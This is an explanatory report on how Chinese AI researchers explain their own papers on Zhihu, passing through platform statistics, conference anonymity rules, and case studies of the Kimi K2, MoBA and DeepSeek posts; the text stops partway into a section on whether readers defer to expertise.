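# Chinese AI researchers explaining their own papers on Zhihu

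## What Zhihu is and what paper authors post there

Zhihu (知乎) is a Chinese question-and-answer website that also hosts long articles. It opened in 2011, and English speakers usually compare it to Quora. Some Chinese machine learning researchers use it to explain their own papers in Chinese. Such a post is called 作者解读, "author explanation". English-speaking researchers do something similar in threads on X (formerly Twitter) or on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend).

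### The site

Most of Zhihu consists of question pages, where one user asks something and others post answers of any length. Readers vote answers up or down, and the votes strongly influence which answer a newcomer sees first. *Academic use of social media in China* (Liu and Shu, 2023), a review of the platforms that Chinese scholars use, contrasts Zhihu with Baidu Zhidao, an older site whose answers come up as search results. Zhihu relies on experts for comprehensive answers, and its users can edit a question and comment on other people's replies.

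Votes alone no longer determine how widely Zhihu distributes a post. Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes a system based on a large language model that combines the model's own reasoning with outside evidence and community signals. The company uses it to promote posts rated trustworthy and limit the distribution of posts rated poor. The announcement does not give the weight of each factor, so an author whose answer gets little distribution can't easily tell whether readers' reactions or the model's assessment was responsible.

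A column article (专栏文章) is a standalone post whose title the writer chooses. Readers find it by following the writer, by searching or through Zhihu's recommendations. An answer also reaches people who visit the question, including people who have never heard of the author, but it appears alongside other people's answers.

*Engage Wider Audience or Facilitate Quality Answers?* (2023) examines 837 science-related questions on Zhihu that had drawn 157,684 answers, an average of nearly 190 each. The people asking used hedges and data to look rigorous, and counter-intuitive or emotional statements to attract readers. The researchers found a tension between wide participation and good answers. A scientist who replies to such a question writes under a title that someone else wrote and other users can edit.

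Zhihu's users have a reputation for being educated and technical. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) cites earlier analyses in which most users were technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people. Zhihu's founder, Zhou Yuan, said the company had targeted educated professionals whose expertise the rest of the internet undervalued (Cheng, *After three profitable quarters, Zhihu says its trust-first model is paying off*, an interview published in partnership with Zhihu). The reputation is probably fair for the AI pages, but it describes the site as a whole less well than it used to. Paid content and related licensing, a business in which fiction plays a large part, brought in 61.7% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The company also says that about half of its active users in June were under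 30.

第一财经's *知乎2026年Q3财报* (2026) reports that Zhihu had an average of 14.1 million monthly paying members in the third quarter of 2026, revenue of 659 million yuan for the quarter, and more than 1 billion accumulated pieces of content by the end of it. At the end of June, Zhihu counted 81.5 million people who had ever created content there. It called its monthly active user base "stable" but gave no number. The figure of 220 million that still circulates refers to registered users in 2019, a much broader measure.

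The figures for AI discussion on Zhihu are company claims. In its coverage of the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Zhihu had two booths, the Chinese technology outlet Leitech reported that the site had more than 20 million AI enthusiasts and practitioners and more than 50 million AI-related discussions, with nearly 100 billion views in total. Leitech did not define "enthusiast" or "discussion". According to 金融界's *知乎三季度营收6.59亿元基本持平，营销服务收入同比增长5%重回正增长* (2026), long posts about AI rose 300% in a year and the number of creators from other fields who joined in rose 172%, but the article gives no starting number for either. These figures suggest that AI is a big and growing subject on Zhihu, but they don't show how many posts discuss research papers or how many come from people writing about their own papers.

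Zhihu also has a financial interest in DeepSeek, a laboratory that its users discuss and that has published on the site. In November 2026, Zhihu confirmed that a fund it had invested in holds a low single-digit percentage of DeepSeek. 毕 (2026) reports in *知乎砸15亿元布局AI，还投资了DeepSeek，CEO：不会影响主营业务* that Zhihu's share of that fund is below 30%, so its own interest in DeepSeek is smaller still. There is no sign that the stake affects what readers see, but it is relevant when comparing DeepSeek's posts with a competitor's, because Zhihu runs the ranking and gains a little when DeepSeek does well.

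### What counts as an author explanation

An author explanation is a post in which a researcher explains their own paper in Chinese. It usually takes one of three forms.

The type of post most characteristic of Zhihu is an answer to an evaluation question. These questions begin with 如何评价, roughly "what do you make of", followed by the name of a paper, a model or an event. A user posts one when something new appears, and other people in the field give their opinions. Then one of the authors answers too. This answer appears in the same list as those from competitors, engineers who have tried the code, and students who skimmed the abstract, and readers vote on all of them.

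An author can instead write a column article, which suits a long explanation of a method or the story of a project. The laboratory can also post from its own account. Companies have had accounts on the site for years. In posts up to the end of 2020, Mao and Shi-Kupfer found accounts belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and the Tencent Research Institute was among the most active of the Chinese institutions. A laboratory's post can also be an answer or an article, but a reader often can't tell which author wrote it or whether it came from the communications staff.

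In November 2025, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K2 Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Instead of holding a launch event, the team took questions on Reddit and Zhihu. This is a borderline case of researchers explaining their own papers, because the developers are explaining their own work but readers pick the topics and may ask about things no paper would cover. Still, it shows a leading laboratory treating Zhihu as a place to talk with technical readers, and as the Chinese counterpart of Reddit, which English speakers already used for this purpose.

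Many posts on Zhihu explain other people's papers. A doctoral student might work through a new architecture, or an engineer might report on an attempt to reproduce a result. Chinese readers call these posts 解读 as well, and some are better written than the authors' own. But these writers know the work only from the paper, while an author also knows what the team tried first and which experiments were left out.

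WeChat public accounts are the other common source of Chinese explanations. WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, has let organisations and individuals publish articles to subscribers in the app since August 2012. Cong, Fang and Costas (2022), in *WeChat Uptake of Chinese Scholarly Journals*, found public accounts for 511 (65.3%) of 782 Chinese journals in the social sciences and humanities. Those accounts had published more than 193,000 posts, which received about 273 million clicks. Much of the AI traffic goes to technology media such as Jiqizhixin and Leiphone, whose staff write about new work for a wide audience.

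Mao and Shi-Kupfer offer the best available comparison of who writes on WeChat and Zhihu. They collected 395 opinion pieces on AI ethics from WeChat public accounts and 372 from Zhihu, all published by the end of 2020, and sorted them by type of author.

| Type of author | WeChat public accounts | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and academics | 47.1% | 14.0% |
| Technology industry | 18.0% | 16.1% |
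| Media | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| Government-affiliated | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| General public | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| Other | 4.3% | not given |

Academics made up a far larger share of the people writing about AI ethics on WeChat than on Zhihu, which may surprise readers who think of Zhihu as the researchers' site. But AI ethics draws philosophers and policy scholars, so the mix of writers could be quite different for a paper on training methods. The sample also depended on what two search engines returned. The near absence of media outlets from Zhihu probably carries over better to other subjects, because an outlet with subscribers on WeChat has less reason to compete for votes under somebody else's question.

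Authors and journalists can both publish on either Zhihu or WeChat, so the platform alone doesn't show whether a post is an author's own explanation. It can be hard to establish who wrote a Zhihu post, because most users give no details of their identity and the backgrounds they do give are self-declared. In the first half of 2026, Zhihu added two kinds of professional verification, one for achievements in competitions and scientific research and one for open-source projects. These badges support a user's claim to be a researcher, but readers still have to check the paper's author list to see whether that user helped write it.

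### How common the practice is

People who follow Chinese AI research often call author explanations on Zhihu widespread, based on what they have observed. The studies that might have counted these explanations measured something else, and the standard Western tools for tracking attention to research have never been able to detect them.

Those tools are called altmetrics, and they measure attention to a paper by its online mentions instead of its citations. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *The poor altmetric performance of publications authored by researchers in mainland China*, showed that they can badly underrepresent Chinese work. The team looked up the attention scores of 6,076 biotechnology and applied microbiology papers published in open-access journals in 2015, and the number of Twitter accounts that had shared each one. Of the papers whose authors all worked in mainland China,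 46% had at least one tweet, compared with 58% of the papers with no mainland authors. The average attention score was 1.23 for the first group and 2.41 for the second. The two groups did not differ significantly in citations, so weaker citation impact doesn't explain the gap.

This is in good part because papers got much of their attention from the authors' own country. About 35% of the accounts that tweeted American papers were in the United States, and 44% of those that tweeted Indian papers were in India. Only 1.66% of those that tweeted Chinese papers were in China. Mainland China blocks Twitter, which Wang and colleagues give as part of the cause. The data also covered Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblog, but included only ten shares of eight papers there.

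The study is now old, and it concerns biotechnology. It shows only that the counts covered the wrong places, and it could not determine whether there was a lively Chinese discussion of those 6,076 papers elsewhere. The gap remained in 2023, when Liu and Shu listed the indicators available for individual papers on Chinese platforms. Their list covered document-sharing sites, blogs, Weibo and WeChat, but not Zhihu.

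Two Chinese information scientists, 刘 and 孙 (2022), had already argued that Zhihu belonged on such a list. In *中文社交媒体中学术论文的使用行为研究*, published in the journal *Documentation, Information and Knowledge*, they gathered cases in which Zhihu users brought academic papers into answers and column articles. They coded each case by the setting in which the paper came up, how it was used and the surrounding context. The uses were varied and complex, with some regular patterns. They argued for Zhihu as an altmetric source because these uses reflect what is valuable in a paper and bring it more attention, and because Zhihu could partly make up for the lack of Chinese data in the mainstream indicators.

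That seems a good reason to count mentions. But a "use" here means any mention of a paper, for any purpose, so someone who links a study to win an argument is counted along with the scientist who ran it. The summary of findings doesn't give the share of posts by the papers' own authors.

A later study, *学术论文知乎提及量的影响因素研究* (2025), uses regression on posts from 29 Zhihu topics to relate the number of mentions to features of the papers and posts. Papers with more citations got more mentions. Longer posts and posts with more links were also associated with more mentions, while long titles and long reference lists had a slight negative effect. The link with citations gives some support for treating Zhihu attention as a signal of scholarly interest. The researchers left author characteristics, the part relevant to this report, to future work.

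Mao and Shi-Kupfer traced 14% of the Zhihu posts they studied to academics. These posts, about 52 in all, were about AI ethics, and nothing indicates that the writers were discussing their own papers. Zhihu says that people from universities and laboratories contribute a growing amount of AI content, but it gives no figure.

Someone could make a rough count without much difficulty by taking every paper with a first author in mainland China from one large machine learning conference, searching Zhihu for each title, and recording whether any author had posted about it. Repeating this for a few years would also show whether the habit is growing or fading, which is unclear because by 2026 some researchers were saying they preferred X.

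## Choosing where to explain a paper, and writing the Zhihu post

### Zhihu or somewhere else

Most of the researchers who say they prefer X appear in one article, *Chinese AI Researchers Are Finding Their Voice on X* (Yang, 2026), a WIRED newsletter. Yang found about 30 X accounts whose owners said they worked at Moonshot AI, including two of its cofounders. Staff at three other Chinese laboratories, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek, also post there. Meng Fanqing, who worked on the Kimi K2.5 model as an intern at Moonshot and later cofounded the startup Evolvent AI, called X "the best community" for AI discussion. He said it reaches Chinese and foreign readers at once and keeps recommending people from his field.

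A Moonshot researcher, who spoke anonymously because he didn't have permission to talk to the press, was harsher about Zhihu. In March 2026 the company published a paper that drew wide attention in China and abroad, including praise from Elon Musk. The researcher said almost everyone on Zhihu talked about the authors' backgrounds, their ages (one was 17) and who their parents were, as did people on Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), a Chinese social app popular with young, educated city dwellers. He said foreign readers discussed the technical details. He also found Zhihu's readers more mean-spirited than those on X, and thought Zhihu had more low-quality AI-written text.

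This is one person's impression of one unusual paper. The paper has a 17-year-old author whose work Elon Musk has praised, which makes it a news story, and people gossip about news stories. A routine paper on training methods might get fewer but better readers on Zhihu.

Yang also writes that expert contributors have gradually left since 2020, as Zhihu turned towards fiction. But the article's example, the mathematician and 2026 Fields medallist Deng Yu, announced on Zhihu in 2018 that he would stop posting because of low-quality content. So the complaint is older than the turn to fiction, and laboratories still used the site afterwards. Moonshot took questions there in November 2025.

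For *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), Afra Wang interviewed an engineer she calls H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He deleted Zhihu soon after ChatGPT came out because he was tired of recycled content and second-hand opinions, and spent his time on LessWrong instead. Yet when Wang asked whether Zhihu was China's LessWrong, he said yes, with reservations. Weibo had collapsed and WeChat had no real public debate, which left Zhihu, "a least-worst option", as the only Chinese venue for technical discussion.

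H thinks Zhihu lacks accountability. He said that somebody on X will contradict even a famous researcher, whereas China's senior AI figures live in a bubble where public criticism is unthinkable. Wang thinks less of Zhihu than H does. She compares it to 4chan, an anonymous English-language message board with a bad reputation, and thinks it rewards confident pronouncements, especially from young men with degrees from Tsinghua University. Her article is an edited translation of a long conversation, so some of H's phrasing is probably hers.

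The fifth person is Tiezhen Wang, an independent analyst who told Yang that X helps Chinese laboratories get feedback and find collaborators. He had advised Moonshot in 2025 to make its researchers more visible on social media, so three of the five have some tie to the company. None of them speaks as a researcher who regularly explains papers on Zhihu and is happy there. H comes closest to defending the site, but he left it. However, researchers who are content with Zhihu had little reason to appear in an article about X, and nobody has counted the Moonshot staff who post on Zhihu.

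The people who moved to X also had reasons unrelated to how well it works for explaining papers. Meng said that after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in early 2025, Chinese researchers began to think about their international branding. X is good for that even if Zhihu's readers are excellent.

| | Zhihu | X | LessWrong | Xiaohongshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Chinese | Mostly English for AI research | English | Chinese |
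| Usual length | Any, including long articles | Short posts, often in a thread | Long essays | Short posts built around pictures |
| Readers | Engineers, students, general public | AI researchers in China and abroad | People interested in AI alignment and theory | Young and urban, less technical than on X |
| Who replies | Any user, by comment or rival answer | Any user, but mainland China blocks the site | Registered members | Any user, by comment |
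| Finding it later | Search, or the question page | Mostly a link or a search; the feed moves on | Search and topic tags | Search within the app |

For most authors, the choice depends on which readers they need. Chinese engineers and students who would struggle with a technical argument in English are on Zhihu, and a thread on X won't reach many of them. Foreign colleagues are on X. LessWrong suits papers relevant to alignment, since its readers come for that topic. Some junior researchers have started posting about their work on Xiaohongshu, but its audience probably wouldn't appreciate a derivation. Authors can post in two places, and the main drawback is having to write the explanation twice.

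Zhihu posts can also turn up in searches years later. *Engage Wider Audience or Facilitate Quality Answers?* reports that searches made in October 2022, without logging in, returned questions from as early as January 2012. Each search returned only 100 to 200 questions, so an old post can still be hard to find if many questions cover the same subject. There is no comparable measurement for X or Xiaohongshu.

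### When to post

Machine learning conferences mostly review papers double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. An author's post on Zhihu reveals who wrote the paper to any reviewer who reads Chinese and comes across it. Three of the main venues still allow authors to publish under their own names during review, but their terms differ.

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, allows non-anonymous versions of a paper on preprint servers, personal websites and social media. Its handbook tells reviewers not to look for them. But it warns that "aggressive advertising of papers under submission may be deemed a violation" of the double-blind policy, and that papers violating the policy will be rejected without review. It does not define "aggressive". Public versions of the paper must not include the phrase "Under review at NeurIPS". It is sensible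 to leave that phrase out of a Zhihu post too, since a reviewer could use it to identify the submission.

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, lets authors put papers on a preprint server during review, and its 2027 guidelines contain no rule about publicity on social media. Submissions closed on September 16, 2026, and authors get their decisions on December 9. The conference then publishes the authors' names and the reviews for every submission, including the rejected ones. ICLR argues in a post on submission policies that authors who ask people to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to publicly put their names to it, whatever the outcome. Zhihu readers will therefore soon be able to compare an author's explanation of a paper with its reviews.

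Until early 2024, authors in computational linguistics could not post or advertise a non-anonymous preprint from one month before submission until the end of review. ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for the field's main conferences, now lets them post and discuss preprints at any time. It gives priority to reviewers who don't know who the authors are, and it warns that sharing a paper widely makes reviewers harder to recruit. The conferences also planned awards for work that its authors had not publicised.

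*The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) looked at what happened after that change. Of the 75 researchers surveyed, 56.0% promoted their papers only after acceptance, 17.3% did so before submission and 21.3% did not actively promote them. The study also analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers. Papers from the 50 institutions that publish most scored an average of 3.47 out of 5 when reviewers said they knew who the authors were, and 3.21 when they did not. Scores for other institutions did not differ significantly. Authors from institutions ranked below 250th seemed to get clearer reviews when the reviewer knew who they were, with the share of reviews containing vague comments falling from 49% to 28%.

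So an early post might help an author from Tsinghua more than one from a small provincial university. The evidence for this is indirect, though. Reviewers can recognise authors in many ways besides a social media post, and well-known authors may have written better papers. None of the 14 people whom Pranav and colleagues interviewed came from East Asia, so the interviews provide little evidence of how Chinese authors weigh the question.

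It seems best to hold back the Zhihu post until the preprint is public. At ICLR the whole wait is twelve weeks. Once the preprint is out, waiting risks letting other people's answers collect votes first, because someone may open an evaluation question about it. The conference decides what counts as aggressive advertising, but that label is much harder to apply to a single post that explains the method than to a campaign of posts with requests for votes.

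### Answer or article, and how to frame it

On Zhihu, an author has to choose between answering a question and writing a column article, and then decide how to present the work. *Engage Wider Audience or Facilitate Quality Answers?* has the most detailed evidence on presentation. It covers science questions in general rather than posts by authors, but it can still help an author guess what sort of replies a given framing attracts.

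The researchers collected 837 questions by searching for phrases such as "research finds" and "research shows". They analysed only the 324 that asked something specific about a particular piece of research. These questions had 34,334 answers. Health and medicine made up 43.8% of the 324 questions, while computers and technology made up 1.2%, or about four questions.

Two of the researchers drew up a list of strategies from 50 of the questions, checked that they agreed on how to apply it, and labelled the rest. They found nine strategies in the titles. The most common was stirring emotion (44.8% of questions), followed by naming the researchers' institution or background (38.6%), quoting a key finding (34.0%) and making a counter-intuitive claim (32.0%). Askers used hedges such as "possibly" in 17.9% of titles. The researchers found eight more strategies in the descriptions below the titles,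 such as giving the source of the paper or opening with a short introduction.

The average question had about 620,000 views and 109 answers. The researchers labelled 1,000 answers for quality by hand and trained a language model to label the others. The model classified 86.4% of answers as on topic, 64.9% as justifying their claims with reasoning and 50.7% as offering evidence.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how each strategy related to audience size and answer quality, controlling for factors such as the subject and the asker's number of followers. The table shows some of the results. A figure above 1 means the strategy was associated with more of what the column measures, and a figure below 1 means less. The figures for views and answers are ratios of counts, and those in the other two columns are ratios of odds.

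| Strategy | Views | Answers | Answers with evidence | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional title | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Researchers' background in title | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.89* | 0.88* |
| Counter-intuitive title | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.17* |
| Hedged title | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.17* |
| Source of the paper | – | 1.03 | 1.17* | 1.23* |
| Links to other material | – | 0.96 | 0.91* | 0.89* |
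| Details of the method | – | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Short introduction | – | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.18* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result in the two quality columns. The researchers did not analyze how a question's description relates to its views, because users can't see the description until they open the question.

The tension between reaching a wide audience and getting good answers is clearest in two of the title strategies. Questions with emotional titles got 57% more answers of no better quality, and those that named the researchers' background got more answers but worse ones. Across all the questions, a higher number of answers went with a smaller share that gave evidence, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Questions that gave the paper's source or opened with a short introduction were exceptions, with slightly more answers and better reasoning. Adding either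 one takes an author a few minutes at most.

These are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and the figures for views and answers look more precise than they are. The Poisson regression behind them assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average. The average number of answers was 109 and the standard deviation was 202 (a variance of about 40,800), so the published standard errors are almost certainly too small. I would not treat a difference between 1.03 and 1.08 as meaningful.

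One reason for an author to write a column article instead of an answer is that questions could link to it in place of someone else's summary. In the same sample, 63.0% of questions linked to supplementary material, mostly second-hand explanations in Chinese, while 38.6% gave the source of the paper. Some of the explanations were sensational media articles, which may be why links to supplementary material were associated with worse answers. In one case, the asker linked to a paper in English, and another user added a Chinese article in which experts explained it.

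If an evaluation question already exists, it seems worth writing both a column article and an answer. The article can give the full explanation under a title the author controls, and the answer can be shorter and link to it. If there is no question yet, the article is enough to start with.

An author can sometimes correct the question too. The researchers read 536 edits to 66 questions and found users correcting mistranslations, exaggerations and missing conditions. One user wrote in a title that inactivated booster vaccines were 20–30% less effective than mRNA boosters, and another added that this applied to people who had already had two doses of inactivated vaccine. Zhihu locks editing once a question has enough good answers or reaches the site's list of popular questions, so it's better to correct a misleading title early.

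The findings are less certain to apply to an author's own post, but some of them make sense for other reasons too. A link to the paper, along with its English title, lets readers check the explanation. Questions with details of the method got 16% fewer answers, but the details are still worth including if the author wants replies from people who might use the method. Inviting those people to reply also helps. Askers who followed more accounts got better-reasoned answers (an odds ratio of 1.26), and the researchers suspect that these askers had invited suitable people to reply.

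### How a post goes wrong

The Moonshot researcher complained about a common problem: readers discuss the authors and ignore the work. This also happened in the science questions. When a title paired a famous researcher or institution with a controversial result, some answers criticised the researcher and didn't address the result. A comment section full of ages, degrees and employers is a sign of this problem. Keeping the institution out of the title gives readers one less reason to focus on the authors, though it wouldn't have prevented this for a paper with a 17-year-old author.

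A title can also claim more than the paper does. The author will notice this when people start arguing against a result that the experiments never showed. Another user may correct the wording of a question, but only the author can correct a column article's title.

Popularity is harder to interpret. If Afra Wang is right that Zhihu rewards confidence and a Tsinghua degree, a post can get many votes without anyone checking the argument. A question about a particular step, or a report from someone who ran the code, is better evidence that readers followed it. The absence of objections means little, since only 7.3% of the answers in the science sample engaged with what other users had written.

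Some posts fail because they only translate the abstract into Chinese. H left Zhihu over recycled content, and the Moonshot researcher complained about machine-written text. Readers who share these complaints have no reason to finish a post that any person or chatbot could have written from the paper.

The problems a Zhihu post causes with a conference may be the hardest to spot. At NeurIPS, a post could lead to rejection without review. In computational linguistics, wide publicity shrinks the pool of reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper. An author assigned a poorly matched reviewer will probably never learn whether the post was a factor.

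## Judging an author's post and what it adds to the paper

Before relying on an author's explanation, a reader should check, in order, who wrote it, which version of the paper it discusses, which claims appear only in the post, and how informed readers replied. For many posts, the writer can't be confirmed. Moonshot and MiniMax staff have a reputation for explaining their designs in public, but only one of the explanations considered here, about Kimi K2, has both a confirmed author and a confirmed Zhihu address.

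### Who wrote it, and about which version

Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, answered a Zhihu question about Kimi K2 soon after the model came out in July 2025. He disclosed that he had helped deliver it. An English machine translation of his answer includes his name and a link to the original.

The first page of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), credits only the "Kimi Team". The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), about a Portuguese-language model, names the Kimi K2 authors individually in its references, and Shaowei Liu is among them. Two people can share a name, but the Zhihu poster's employer and detailed knowledge of the design also fit.

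An author's name can differ between versions of a paper. *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot's method for reducing the computation needed to process long texts, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with only the most relevant blocks of earlier text. The preprint lists a Neo Y. Zhang, and the version published at NeurIPS lists Yutao Zhang in the same place, presumably the same person. Someone who checked a Zhihu profile against only one version could wrongly conclude that its owner was not an author.

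Inside knowledge doesn't prove authorship either. BestHub's *Inside MoBA* includes the kind of history that papers leave out: the project began in late May 2023, the target soon grew from 16,000 tokens of context to 128,000, and the first design added an extra attention step at every layer. It reads like a team member's account, but nothing confirms which team member wrote it or that it first appeared on Zhihu. It is therefore only a lead to follow up.

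Reku's post, in *Literal Zhihu Post Translation*, is harder to judge. This Zhihu user describes working on the training infrastructure for attention residuals, a technique that lets a network's layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. According to the post, the full version ran into limits in how the team split training across machines, because it made communication and memory use uneven. That is useful to anyone planning to try the method, but nobody has matched the handle to a name on the paper, so a reader should cite it as a claim by a self-described contributor.

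On October 30, 2025, MiniMax's company account explained on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, why its M2 model uses full attention, which lets the model use all the earlier text when processing each token. The post has no named author and no confirmed Zhihu version. According to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse*, MiniMax's stated reason was that forms of attention needing less computation weren't ready for production. About six months later, the company adopted one of them for M3. The date on a post therefore matters, because even a genuine reason may only have been true for a while.

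Dates also matter when matching a post to a paper. Liu told readers to look out for an "upcoming tech report", which Moonshot posted on July 28, 2025 and revised in February 2026. His first readers could compare his account with the model's configuration file but not with the experiments behind it.

Small differences between versions of a paper can confuse a search. The MoBA preprint says that the method already handled long requests to Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. In the NeurIPS abstract, Lu and colleagues mention only "actual production workloads", probably because of double-blind review. A reader could not confirm a post about MoBA's use in Kimi from the conference abstract alone.

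### What the Kimi K2 answer adds

K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This lets K2 have 1.04 trillion parameters while using only a small part of them at a time. Its design closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from a competitor, and readers had been comparing the two.

Liu's most interesting disclosure is that the team ran many small experiments on alternative architectures before training K2, and none beat DeepSeek-V3's. In the translation, Liu says that "at best they tied." The team was already changing the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) and making the model larger, and it didn't want a third untested change. Liu also called Moonshot a small company and said that V3's costs were about the most it could bear. The team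 therefore set out to keep V3's structure and find settings that lowered the loss, a measure of prediction error, without raising costs.

The architecture section of the technical report describes a "similar design" to V3 and does not mention the failed alternatives. The table compares the report's account of each choice with Liu's.

| Choice | *Kimi K2* | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Keep V3's basic structure | Similar design, based on scaling experiments | No alternative beat it |
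| 384 experts, up from 256 | Reaches the same loss with 1.15 times less training computation | Adds about 2.5 GB of memory traffic per GPU when generating text |
| 64 attention heads, down from 128 | Going back to 128 would cut loss by 0.5–1.2% but add 83% to inference computation at 128,000 tokens | Saves about 5 GB per GPU, more than the extra experts cost |
| One layer without experts, down from three | No reason given | Only the first layer used its experts unevenly |
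| No grouping of experts | No reason given | Grouping helps when a GPU holds several experts, and Moonshot spreads them more thinly |

Attention heads are the parallel units that compute how much each earlier token matters to the current one. The report discusses the number of heads mainly in relation to long texts. Liu presents reducing the number as a way to offset the additional experts, which makes it easier to see why the team made both changes together. The two accounts are compatible, and the report gives a number for the effect on loss, which Liu describes only as tiny.

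A reader can check some of Liu's arithmetic. He assumes the experts are spread over 128 GPUs, so each GPU holds three of K2's experts plus one shared expert per layer, compared with two plus one for V3. Each expert has three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, or about 44 million parameters. Four experts in each of K2's 60 expert layers come to 10.6 billion parameters, and three in each of V3's 58 come to 7.7 billion. At one byte per parameter, the difference is 2.9 GB, a little more than Liu's rounded 2.5 GB but still well below the 5 GB saving.

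Later in the translation, though, Liu explains that K2 doesn't group its experts because each device holds at most one, which doesn't fit the 128-GPU layout, where each holds three. Perhaps that layout was only a convenient basis for comparison, or the translation garbled a sentence. Anyone who wants to reuse the argument should read the Chinese. Liu also warned that his estimates assumed Moonshot's particular GPUs and that readers shouldn't copy the settings blindly.

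The claim about failed alternatives is harder to assess, because Liu didn't say how many there were, how large the test models were or how close the ties were. It isn't an obvious boast, since he was admitting that his colleagues hadn't improved on a competitor's design. But it also gave him a reply to anyone who thought Moonshot had copied DeepSeek for lack of ideas. It seems reasonable to believe that the team tried and failed to improve on V3's design, but not to conclude from this that the design was the best available.

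Authors sometimes report a method's weaknesses in the paper itself, so it's worth checking there before crediting a post with unusual candour. Lu and colleagues report that MoBA sometimes did worse than full attention during supervised fine-tuning, the stage when a model learns from example responses. They suspected that too little of the training signal was reaching the earlier text, so they kept full attention in the last few layers, three of 32 in their main test model. That model also used MoBA only to read the prompt and switched to full attention to generate text. With these changes it scored 0.7818 on a long-text benchmark, against 0.7849 for full attention. A reader who saw only the headline speed-up, 6.5 times at a million tokens, would not know that it applied to reading the prompt.

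### DeepSeek's profit of 545%

On March 1, 2025, DeepSeek opened an official Zhihu account and posted an overview of the system that runs its V3 and R1 models. The news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) called the overview a Zhihu exclusive in *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%*, although DeepSeek also put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. No individual signed the overview, and readers had no paper with the same figures to check the company's account against.

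Most of the article is about engineering. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines, which lets it process more requests together and leaves each GPU with fewer experts to read from memory. This makes the system more complicated, so the article also explains how to hide communication delays and balance the load. But news coverage focused on the article's calculation of one day's costs and revenue.

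Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives the inputs. The service occupied an average of 226.75 nodes over 24 hours, with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs in each, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, the day's revenue would have been $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955:

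474,955 / 87,072 ≈ 545% of cost

474,955 / 562,027 ≈ 85% of revenue

The second figure is what English-speaking accountants usually call a profit margin, and it can't exceed 100%. DeepSeek's Chinese term, 成本利润率, means profit relative to cost, so headlines about a "profit margin" of 545% made a high but possible figure seem impossible.

Neither percentage describes what DeepSeek earned. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) explained that V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and developers got a discount at night. In *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, Durán reported that DeepSeek itself said its actual revenue was "substantially lower". Durán also noted that the costs left out research and training.

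The profit figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If renting a GPU cost $4 an hour instead of $2, the profit would fall from 545% of cost to about 223%. At $2 an hour, DeepSeek would cover the rental as long as it collected more than about 15% of the theoretical revenue. It didn't disclose what share it collected, so readers can't tell from the article whether the service made money that day. The article is still good evidence that running the models was cheap relative to R1's list price.

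DeepSeek's engineering claims have better support than its revenue figures, which no outsider could check. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team rebuilt the system with open-source software on 96 Nvidia H100 GPUs. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each node of eight GPUs processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second, nearly matching the performance DeepSeek had reported. The team released its code so others could repeat the test.

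### Reading the replies

DeepSeek's article drew nearly 600 comments and more than 5,000 likes, according to Pandaily. The comments that news outlets quoted were mostly praise. One algorithm engineer who often answers questions about language models wrote that DeepSeek was as important as OpenAI. Such comments show that practitioners were impressed, but they don't help a reader decide whether the load-balancing method works.

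Replies to another DeepSeek paper, on a form of sparse attention called NSA, were more informative. 环球网 quoted a Zhihu user with a master's degree in computing from Fudan University, who described the method's three components. One compresses earlier text, another selects blocks of it, and the third attends to the most recent tokens. Another user, xcjthu, had worked on InfLLM, a Tsinghua University group's method that the NSA paper cites. He thought the best part of the paper was how well the method suited the hardware.

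The Fudan graduate's reply is evidence that an informed reader could follow the method. The InfLLM researcher had worked on the same problem, so could also judge whether the method was an advance, but people are usually happy to praise a paper that cites their group. Neither mentions running the code in the quoted replies. The article also praises Zhihu as a place for technical discussion, so it probably favours impressive replies.

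When a reply questions a specific step, the author's answer is worth looking for, because the author may have given a missing number or conceded a point that the paper never mentions.

### Do readers defer to expertise?

Likes are easier to interpret than a technical argument, and an author might expect expertise to attract them. Researchers tested a similar idea on 1,585 of the most popular answers in Zhihu's astronomy and climate change sections, collected in 2024. Scientists wrote 284 of the answers, people without a scientific job wrote 1,066, and institutions wrote most of the rest.

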